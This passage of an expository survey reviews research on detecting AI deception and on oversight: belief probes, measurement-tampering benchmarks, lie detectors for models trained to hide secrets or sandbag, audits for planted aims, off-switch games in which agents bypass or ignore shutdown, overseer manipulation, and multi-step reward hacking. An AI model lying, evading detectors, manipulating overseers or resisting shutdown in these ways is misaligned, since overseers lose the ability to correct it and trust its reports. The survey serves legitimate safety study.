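$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}} .$$

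The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one that had learned Alice's scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

These results depended on the layer, with probes on middle layers usually tracking the truth and probes on later layers sometimes following the model's output. An overseer can't choose the layer by checking Bob's answers, because she doesn't know which are correct. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at the best layer, which requires only trusted examples. The method from Burns and colleagues recovered 54 percent of the gap when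 trained on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, although being able to train on all of them is the main advantage of not needing labels.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. With the best kinds of probe, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. However, Bob's name appeared in every one of his questions, and an agent that conceals something may not do so as regularly.

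In four of the datasets, the prompt asks what Bob thinks, for example whether he thinks that a certain city is a regional capital. A model that gives Bob's mistaken answer isn't hiding anything. The experiment is still useful because it suggests that a network can represent a fact separately from someone else's mistaken view of it. For Plan P, the charity's treasurer would need a way to distinguish the agent's estimate of 4 from its prediction that she would say 9. In the experiment, though, Bob's errors followed simple rules, and the researchers had the correct answer to every question.

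### A diamond in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault story into short computer programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and lines of code written for a protector and a robber then change its contents. Three measurements check the highest shine of any item in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other lines have replaced the shine reading and the description, so all three measurements still look right.

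The researchers fine-tuned a small code model to predict the measurements. They gave it 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The diamond was missing from one in five of the untrusted programs that passed all three measurements. The task was to find these programs without labels for the untrusted set.

One successful method used examples of failed tampering. If a program's measurements disagree, something odd must have happened, so the researchers trained a probe to separate programs whose measurements disagreed from those whose measurements agreed. They then used the probe to rank the programs that passed every measurement, with an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe, trained to tell trusted programs from untrusted ones, reached 0.91.

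Both probes could have succeeded by noticing strange code, without finding a belief about the diamond. The researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, and the results barely changed. They took this as a hint that the model was mostly finding patterns in the data, not using its knowledge of Python. A warning about strange code would still be useful to an overseer, but it wouldn't tell her where the diamond was.

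Asking a large model directly has a different problem. Roger and colleagues expected that, in cases beyond human understanding, the model would answer whether *people would think* there is a diamond rather than whether there is one, because its training text contains no answers that required superhuman understanding.

Their results were weaker on less artificial tasks. In one dataset, an AI in a story has to earn a certain profit but might deceive its auditor instead. The probes helped but were far from perfect, and GPT-4 had generated the answers that were counted as correct. In the most realistic dataset, the task was to judge whether a program that had passed its tests was correct, and no method clearly beat the simplest baselines. The researchers also used fixed examples, so no agent was learning to avoid detection.

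### When does a probe find a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann have long doubted that a successful probe must have found a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representation should usually be right, be logically consistent, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The paper cites experiments that show the limits of relying on any one standard.

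Each standard rules out a different kind of probe that only appears to detect beliefs. A probe that tracked how familiar a sentence is might be accurate about capital cities, but it could fail on coherence by labeling both a familiar claim and its equally familiar denial as true. The condition in Burns and colleagues' method tests one small part of coherence. A probe that worked for geography but not for arithmetic would fail on uniformity. Researchers can test use by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes. Mallen and colleagues did this and found that the directions given by a simple difference of averages affected the output far more than those from two other kinds of probe.

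Two of the standards, use and accuracy, need care in a belief check. When a quirky model answers as Bob, its output differs from the truth that the probe recovers, so "use" can't mean that a belief always determines the answer. Accuracy is a difficult standard because people also have false beliefs, and an overseer needs to know about an agent's false beliefs. In Plan R, the agent expects 8 and the true value is 2, so a correct reading of the agent's belief is 8. Researchers who select probes by how often they give the true answer would count that reading as an error.

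*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines belief by behaviour instead. Under this definition, a model believes whatever it answers when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided it answers related questions consistently. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital. Researchers can measure belief in this sense without settling whether models believe things the way people do.

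MASK contains 1,500 examples, each with a factual proposition, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about it. The researchers ask the neutral questions three times, and add two indirect ones if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. A model counts as lying if it answers these questions consistently but contradicts that answer under pressure. For example, a model lies if it correctly answers the neutral questions by saying that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent, then gives a lower figure in a press statement. A model that gave the same wrong figure both times would be inaccurate but honest.

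The researchers tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. They list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Friedl and colleagues proved that a capable enough agent's honest answers are true, but the more capable of these models were not more honest, so belief checks may not improve as agents do.

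An agent that tells the same lie everywhere passes this test. If its reward always depends on hiding the missing money, the treasurer has no neutral setting for asking about the money. Ren and colleagues also left out propositions whose truth is subjective or widely disputed, which excludes most questions about how well a plan serves someone.

### Probes for lies

A probe might catch an agent that always lies, if lying leaves a trace in its activations. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a well-known probe for deception. Its developers had recorded a model's activations on the same sentences when it was told to be honest and when it was told to deceive. In 2025 they reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a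 mistake in the code that set the alarm threshold. With the mistake corrected, the detection rate was 73.2 percent.

High scores can also come from a test that is too uniform. *Rift* (2026) tested a probe on 12 facts each from geography, science and history. When trained on lies about one subject, the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about the others, but the paper acknowledges that it may have learned the surface form of the lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with probes that score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become very fragile when the kind of text changes.

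Sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, are particularly hard for probes to detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B and found AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of statement each was trained on, but probes trained on other kinds of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies. The difference between these lies and other kinds was greater in chat models than in the base models they came from, which suggests that training a model to converse separates them. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them.

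That remedy requires labelled examples of every kind of lie, and an overseer can't label lies she hasn't noticed. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives an example from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. On one of its seven datasets, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only one of three probes detected the lies, and it had been trained on the benchmark itself. The paper instead compares a model's activations on questions it can answer with those on questions nobody can answer. This could expose a false "I don't know" without examples of that lie.

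### Models trained to lie

Most of these lies came from instructions in the prompt. An agent that learned during training to conceal something may represent it differently, but this is difficult to test because a model trained to say false things may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

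They built 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. For each, they wrote instructions describing a secret and collected the reasoning and answers the model produced with them. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the transcripts. One model treats every user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. Each reasons about its secret in its chain of thought and denies it in its answer.

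The researchers tested whether the belief affected more than the models' denials by giving them tasks that relied on it indirectly. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The model that treats users as female chose the feminine form. The gender models behaved as intended on 60 percent of such tasks with the older Qwen and 78 percent with the newer one. This is good evidence of a belief by the standards of uniformity and use.

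Cooney and colleagues then compared lie detectors, including the corrected probe. Another detector read the model's activations as it answered yes or no to "did you lie?" A third looked for a pattern in how strongly the model favoured each answer to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

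| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only cases in which the secret was visible in the reasoning. When they gave the original models the gender secret as an instruction, the "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so training the secret in seems to have weakened the probe. The other two detectors were close to chance even on the instructed version.

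Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to be better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. Nobody yet knows whether this is also true of lies that models have been trained to tell.

How accurate a detector must be depends on what the overseer wants from it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an agent has a hidden aim. She asks about it, the agent denies it, and the detector finds no lie. If the detector is right 91 percent of the time whether or not the agent is lying, she can now be 91 percent confident that the agent has no hidden aim. If it is right 65 percent of the time, she can be only 65 percent confident.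 The best balanced accuracy that any single-layer detector reached on one large model, GLM 5.1, was 91 percent. Cooney and colleagues' example of a claim that could support a safety argument requires at least 95 percent.

### Audits for hidden aims

An auditor who can find a model's secret directly doesn't have to catch the model in a lie. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers recovered it from the model's activations with two methods. One converts the activations at intermediate layers into the words the model would predict from them, and the other breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Methods that used only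 the model's outputs also worked, so access to its internals wasn't essential for this simple secret.

A hidden aim is closer to what an overseer fears. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of two models, each given three planted aims: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The method describes a model's activations using features it shares with a panel of other models, then searches the remainder for features unique to that model. Suppressing the features it found reduced the average expression of the planted aims from 1.000 to 0.000.

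The audit used transcripts in which the model was already pursuing its aim, and suppressing the feature only while the model read the prompt had no effect. The method may therefore have found the behaviour itself rather than a plan that preceded it. The method also works only if the other models lack the aim. If ordinary training on people's approval gave every model the same tendency to make results look better than they are, the search would exclude that tendency as a shared feature.

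### Describing activations in words

Some newer methods produce descriptions instead of scores. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, much like ARC's reporter. A natural language autoencoder has one component that turns activations into a description and another that reconstructs the activations from it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains both methods and tests the effect of further training an oracle on activations from models with a secret word. This training could give the oracle blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it better at reading activations. An overseer who relied on such an oracle might mistake its failure to mention a subject for evidence that the agent had nothing to hide.

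The autoencoder resembles the proposals in ARC's contest that rewarded answers useful to a second AI, and ARC's objection to them also applies to it. Accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains the information, but the description may not mean what a person would take it to mean. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism.

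### Beliefs about the overseer

The researchers had an answer key in all these experiments, nearly always because they had written the secret themselves or could look up the fact. Testing the methods without a key would have been hard. Mallen and colleagues used artificially "hard" questions because they could not have graded the probes on questions that defeat experts. Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in their own work: to prove that a model has a hidden belief, researchers must already be able to detect it in some setting. The tests therefore exclude any belief that no method can detect.

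The beliefs were also nearly all about facts. The user's gender is a fact about the overseer, but not about what she wants. Sycophancy is closer to a belief about her interests, since the lie depends on what the user would like to hear, but the probes looked for the truth of the statement, not the model's view of the user. Another of Cooney and colleagues' models, adapted from *AuditBench* (2026), gives uncritical praise when the user appears to be a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. The model has to judge who is reading, but its developers wrote the rule, and the detectors tested only whether the model lied about following it.

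A probe for "this would be against the treasurer's interests" would be harder to train than a probe for the diamond. The treasurer could label the plans she understands, but for those plans her current judgment is usually the same as the one she would reach with full information. The probe could learn either judgment, and the two differ on Plan P. Someone can eventually open the vault to check for the diamond, but the correct label for a plan is what the treasurer would think if she knew everything relevant, and she may never know that much.

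Researchers could still build a version of the Alice and Bob experiment for this. They would invent an overseer with known preferences, show her some results in full and only part of others, and train an agent on her ratings. They would then train a probe on the cases she saw in full and test whether it recovers her preferences in the other cases or only her ratings. None of the experiments above did this.

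## The off-switch game and the agent that is sincerely mistaken

Even a perfect probe would not correct the agent's mistake about Plan R. The mistake would do little harm if the agent let the treasurer veto the plan, but the agent's decision whether to allow a veto may depend on the same mistaken belief. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision in a simple formal model.

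### Act, switch off or wait

The agent is considering one action. It wants whatever is best for the overseer, but it isn't sure what the action is worth to her. It can act at once, which bypasses her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off. She knows what the action is worth to her, although she could not have written her preferences down in advance.

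Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth

$$0.6\times 3+0.4\times(-2)=1.0 .$$

If the agent waits, a faultless overseer allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6\times 3+0.4\times 0=1.8$. The agent therefore gains 0.8 by leaving her in control of the off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless overseer is never worse than the agent's other options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to both the action being good and the action being bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The result requires the overseer's decision to depend on what the action is worth. If a coin toss decided whether the agent was switched off, waiting would be worth only 0.5,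 and the agent would do better to act.

Real overseers make mistakes. If she errs with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 3+0.4\,e\times(-2)=1.8-2.6e .$$

This falls below 1.0 once $e$ exceeds about 0.31, and above that value the agent acts without her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that accounts for her mistakes using the probability that she stops a good action and the probability that she allows a bad one.

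Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the child does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

### Listening without obeying

Deferring means accepting the overseer's answer. An agent could instead ask her and then decide for itself. Suppose she is wrong 35 percent of the time, and in this case she says no. The agent's confidence that the action is good falls from 60 to about 45 percent, but the action still has an average value of about 0.23, so the agent goes ahead.

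*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses this distinction to argue that the original result is fragile. In its example, an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 percent sure she would want it. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If more than about 1.2 percent of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. That rate would be easy to exceed, since the assistant might mishear her, and people sometimes misstate their preferences, even to themselves.

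Neth also doubts that every agent would want the answer. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent that is unsure it will update its beliefs correctly can also have good reason to refuse free information.

His most damaging point is that if the overseer's answers can mislead, whether the agent accepts a correction depends on its initial beliefs about her preferences. Designers then have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably as hard as specifying her preferences correctly. The agent's uncertainty was supposed to spare them that task, because the agent would always let her correct it.

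### Certain and wrong

If the agent is certain that the action is worth +3 when it is actually worth −2, it calculates that acting is worth 3 and deferring is worth $3(1-e)$. If the overseer errs one time in a hundred, deferring seems to be worth 0.03 less than acting, so the agent acts and she loses 2. If it had deferred, she would have stopped it 99 times in 100, and her average loss would have been 0.02. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when an agent is certain of an action's value, deferring is optimal only if the overseer never errs. Even then, an agent that is certain of +3 gains nothing by deferring.

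This agent passes a belief check. It believes that the action serves the overseer, so a perfect probe would read 3, and a lie detector would find nothing because the agent isn't lying. The agent thinks she would object only by mistake. It is aligned with her on Christiano's narrow definition, since it is trying to do what she wants.

The overseer in this game knows that the action is worth −2, so she could still catch the error if she saw the agent's figure of 3 before it acted. But she would be comparing the agent's belief with her own, which helps only if hers is better. The treasurer's belief was better for Plan R but not for Plan P, and an overseer can't tell from the disagreement alone which case she is in.

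Her objections may not correct the agent either. Suppose her judgments are wrong one time in twenty, and she objects to an action. An agent that was 99.9 percent sure the action was right should become about 98 percent sure, and further independent objections should lower its confidence more. But an agent that is completely certain will stay certain however often she objects.

### Doubt in the wrong place

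An agent can be unsure about the overseer's preferences and still ignore her. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows this with an example from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, the agent tries to maximise a person's reward, but only that person knows exactly what it is.

In a slightly simplified version of Carey's example, a number $\theta$ describes the overseer's preferences. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ to her, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. A correctly programmed agent has good reason to follow her orders, because they reveal $\theta$.

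In one case out of ten, however, a programmer has reversed a sign, and the agent calculates $2+52\theta$ instead. The risky action then seems to be worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1. The agent still doesn't know $\theta$, but nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its decision. It also believes that the overseer occasionally chooses at random, so when she orders the safe action or tells it to shut down, it assumes the order was one of those random choices.

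The faulty agent meets $\theta=1$ in 5 percent of all cases, and she loses 50 each time, which lowers her average by 2.5. She can gain at most 2, so her average is negative whatever orders she gives. An off switch does not help if the agent decides whether to obey it.

The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume that the agent draws correct conclusions about the overseer's preferences. Carey considers such mistakes realistic. No program can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so developers will use approximations, and an off switch is there for when they get something wrong.

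A switch that forces the agent to obey works better. The overseer orders the safe action and shuts the agent down if it disobeys. She gets 1 from each working agent and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the agent can avoid the situations in which the switch works, the faulty one will do so, and the average turns negative again. Carey also considers rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, working agents shut down too. If it exactly replaces what the agent would otherwise have gained, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the agent avoid it. He concludes that the switch should be a small module that developers can verify separately, and that the agent should have no reason to remove it even when the rest of its program is wrong.

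### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the overseer knows everything that is relevant to the action's value. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025). In their version, the overseer reasons perfectly and the agent wants exactly what she wants, but each sees only part of the situation.

In the main example, an overseer wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent writes either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

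| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, its question tells her nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which she allows on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average is then

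$$\frac{3-1+0+5}{4}=1.75 .$$

Under the best policy, then, the agent bypasses her half the time, although neither of them has made a mistake.

If the agent could tell her which kind of code it had written, she could decide correctly in all four cases, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring. Successful informed oversight would therefore remove this reason for bypassing her.

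Smaller improvements can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent always asks her before running code. If she sees the whole number, the best policy has the agent run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. Letting the agent send her a limited message can have the same effect.

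Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown may not be harmless even if it raises the payoff, because the payoff in such a model may leave out part of what the overseer cares about. An agent that runs legacy code without asking and one with Carey's sign error also both bypass the overseer and believe they are helping, so in practice she would have to know whether that belief is true to tell them apart.

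*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever an attentive overseer would ask it to. One condition is that the agent knows what she has observed. If it has to guess, it may attribute her objection to something she missed. But even an agent that knows what she has observed may not consult her. Garber and colleagues prove that if an agent has all the relevant information the overseer has, some optimal policy never defers to her.

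### Less doubt, less deference

The first example shows how deference shrinks as an agent learns more. Keep the values at +3 and −2, and let $p$ be the agent's confidence that the action is good. Deferring pays only while the overseer's error rate is below

$$\frac{2(1-p)}{2+p}.$$

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless overseer | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
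|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 6.9% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.67% |
| 99.9% | 2.995 | 2.997 | 0.067% |

An agent that is 99.9 percent sure defers only to someone who is wrong less than once in about 1,500 decisions, and few people are that reliable about anything complicated.

If the agent's confidence is justified, this is how it should behave, as with the car and the toddler. But the overseer most needs her veto when the confidence is not justified, and the agent decides whether to allow the veto using the same mistaken estimate. Suppose that a type of agent is always certain its actions are good but is right only 95 percent of the time, that the overseer errs 5 percent of the time, and that a good action is worth 3. If a bad action is worth −2, letting the agents act is worth 2.75 on average and keeping the veto about 2.70, so the choice hardly matters.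 If a bad action is worth −200, letting them act is worth −7.15 and keeping the veto about 2.2. The agent ignores this difference because it is certain that its action isn't bad.

A designer could try to keep the agent artificially uncertain about its overseer's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also warn that in their model the overseer is the agent's only source of information about her preferences. With another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn her preferences from that source, and then decide.

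Other researchers have looked for ways to make an agent defer that don't depend on its being unsure of its objective. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, and its agent learns from reward when to act and when to ask. The overseer must then make sure the reward favours asking at the right times, which again requires judging results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Thornley for an agent that has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, and so would not need that uncertainty to defer. Both proposals are part of the wider research on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

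### Which decisions to hand over

An overseer can also protect herself earlier, when she decides what to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) bases that decision on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its *reach*, meaning the options and situations open to it. She may be uncertain about all three.

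Handing over every possible decision demands a great deal. Even if the agent shares her values, she must trust its expectations completely:

$$E_{\text{overseer}}\big[X \mid E_{\text{agent}}[X]\ge t\big]\ \ge\ t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$. If she learns that the agent expects at least 3 from a plan, she must expect at least 3 too. One kind of plan that she knows it overrates is enough to break the condition. If its values may also differ from hers, Herrmann and colleagues prove that she must be able to learn everything about its beliefs and values and still find that it ranks actions as she would. They conclude that universal delegation needs near-perfect alignment.

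Much less is needed when the range of decisions is limited. Suppose the overseer must accept or refuse a bet on rain and thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent. The agent puts the chance at 60 percent when rain is certain and at 40 percent when it is certain to stay dry. She should let the agent decide, whatever the price of the bet, even though its probabilities are far too close to 50 percent. She would do better still if she could read those probabilities. At a price of 0.90 for a payout of 1, the agent refuses the bet even when it puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, but she would know that the bet was a sure win. A belief check can therefore be useful even when the beliefs are inaccurate, provided that the overseer knows how they are inaccurate.

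Herrmann and colleagues show the effect of reach with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and values and decide whether to open boxes. Alice faces one of three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob may face any of these or two others, which average 2.5 and 5 and never contain a loss. The score for each is

$$S=L-G,$$

where $L$ is the average cost of mistakes, including good boxes left shut, and $G$ is the average gain from opening boxes correctly. Lower scores are better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate to him. In plain winnings, the average rises from 0.67 to 1.90, and Alice would still come out ahead if Bob kept 1 from every box for himself. His interests would then differ from hers, but his better options would more than make up for it.

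Greater reach can also give an agent worse options, and a sincerely mistaken agent may take them. The treasurer could therefore restrict what the agent can do. If it has no power to mortgage the building, it can't carry out Plan R. The agent expects 4 from P and 7 from Q, so a belief check now leads to Q, the best plan, while the outcome check still leads to P. The restriction protects the treasurer from the agent's mistake about mortgages even if she doesn't discover it.

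To apply the framework, the overseer needs sound estimates of the agent's accuracy and values. If she overrates its accuracy, she will conclude that she should delegate to an agent that is confidently wrong. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn by repeatedly choosing between deciding for herself and delegating, but they note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. After a year of watching the agent handle small transfers, the treasurer would still know little about how it would judge a mortgage.

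## Agents that act on what their overseer would approve

The treasurer would have less reason to worry about how the agent judges a mortgage if it chose plans by predicting *her* judgement. Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014 and called them approval-directed. For each action open to it, the agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate that action if she considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

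$$a^*=\arg\max_a\; E_{\text{agent}}[\,r(a)\mid k\,],$$

where $r(a)$ is her rating and $k$ is again everything the agent knows. The agent still acts on a belief about the overseer, but the belief is about what she would say, not about what would be good for her.

An agent that accurately predicts the treasurer's ratings does not choose Plan R, because its own preference for R no longer affects its choice. But it picks Plan P, as the outcome check did. It would choose Plan Q only if considering a plan "at length" included learning about the missing money, so the proposal depends on informed oversight. Christiano also acknowledged that the overseer's judgment limits what such an agent can achieve. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

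The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how much better one action is than another, because the agent averages over what she might know. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it is sound. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a detour and 0 to a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so the agent takes the detour.

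### Rating a plan before it can change the rater

An overseer's approval of a plan beforehand differs most from her approval afterwards when the plan would change her. Suppose an agent can either do its job normally or manipulate its overseer into liking whatever it does. The ratings in this example are invented.

| | Rating of normal work | Rating of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer as she is now | 6 | 0 |
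| Overseer after manipulation | 2 | 10 |

An agent that chooses actions to get the highest rating after the event will manipulate the overseer, because she would then rate manipulation 10 and doing the job 6. If the agent instead uses the rating she would give now, it will do its job, because she would now rate manipulation 0.

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, places this idea in a series of attempts to stop agents from wireheading, which means getting a reward by interfering with its source. An agent that predicts its future reward has an incentive to tamper with whatever produces it. A designer can remove that incentive by having the agent judge plans with its current scoring rule, since a plan to rewrite the rule usually scores badly under the existing one. Demski calls this the easy problem. The hard problem arises when the rule refers to a person, for example by measuring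 how much she likes the plan, because the agent can then score well by manipulating her. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes approval direction as the same trick applied a second time, in which the current human evaluates the plan to brainwash her and rejects it.

Christiano also considered an agent that learns from ratings the overseer enters later, including ratings for actions it didn't take. If this agent thinks it will manipulate her with probability $p$, it expects her to rate normal work $6(1-p)+2p=6-4p$ and manipulation $10p$. Manipulation has the higher expected rating once $p$ exceeds about 0.43. The agent therefore behaves if it expects to behave, but has a reason to manipulate her if it expects to do that. Using the rating the overseer would give before the agent acts removes this reason.

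### A stand-in for the overseer

No person can rate every plan an agent considers. Byrnes points out that even a human going about their day considers several plans per second, or millions per year, and that useful AI labour would take many such years. The agent therefore needs to use a learned model of the overseer when it makes decisions. Byrnes develops two difficulties with using such a model that Demski had raised.

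One problem is that the stand-in may differ from the real person. If the stand-in has wrongly learned that the treasurer approves of anything with a rising graph, the agent will act on that, and she may never see the plans it rejected. The other problem is that the stand-in is limited to her knowledge. An agent trying to invent advanced nanotechnology may consider an experiment described in concepts she has never met, and a faithful imitation of her could not evaluate it. If the stand-in learns the new concepts, it no longer models her as she is, and someone has to decide whether its judgement is still hers.

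Byrnes doubts that Christiano's own remedy, amplification, would work well enough for very powerful AI. He looks instead at human pride. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to win it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. Although the trick would please the real Hugh later, the Hugh whom Alex imagines while considering it is appalled. In Byrnes's account, this imagined Hugh plays the same role in Alex's thinking as the stand-in would in an approval-directed agent.

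People sometimes behave this way, so the arrangement is at least possible in a capable mind. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build it. He concedes in footnotes that Alex might cheat anyway if other motives outweighed his pride, and that what matters is Alex's belief about what Hugh values. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that his post contained no plan for aligning AI, only a case study that might help someone find one.

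### Training each step on foresight

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a related idea into a training method. It is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested it on three tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with all the rewards that follow. For an action $a_i$ taken in state $s_i$, the two methods maximise

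$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i)+E\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big],\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. She makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to weigh long-term considerations, but only those that make sense to her.

MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by combining two or more steps that wouldn't earn it separately. In the first task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests are equally correct, and the program passes 70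 percent of the thorough ones and all the trivial ones. Leaving out some small penalties, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with $0.1+0.7=0.8$ for thorough tests and $0.1+1.0=1.1$ for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 either way, so the agent has no incentive to make its tests easy.

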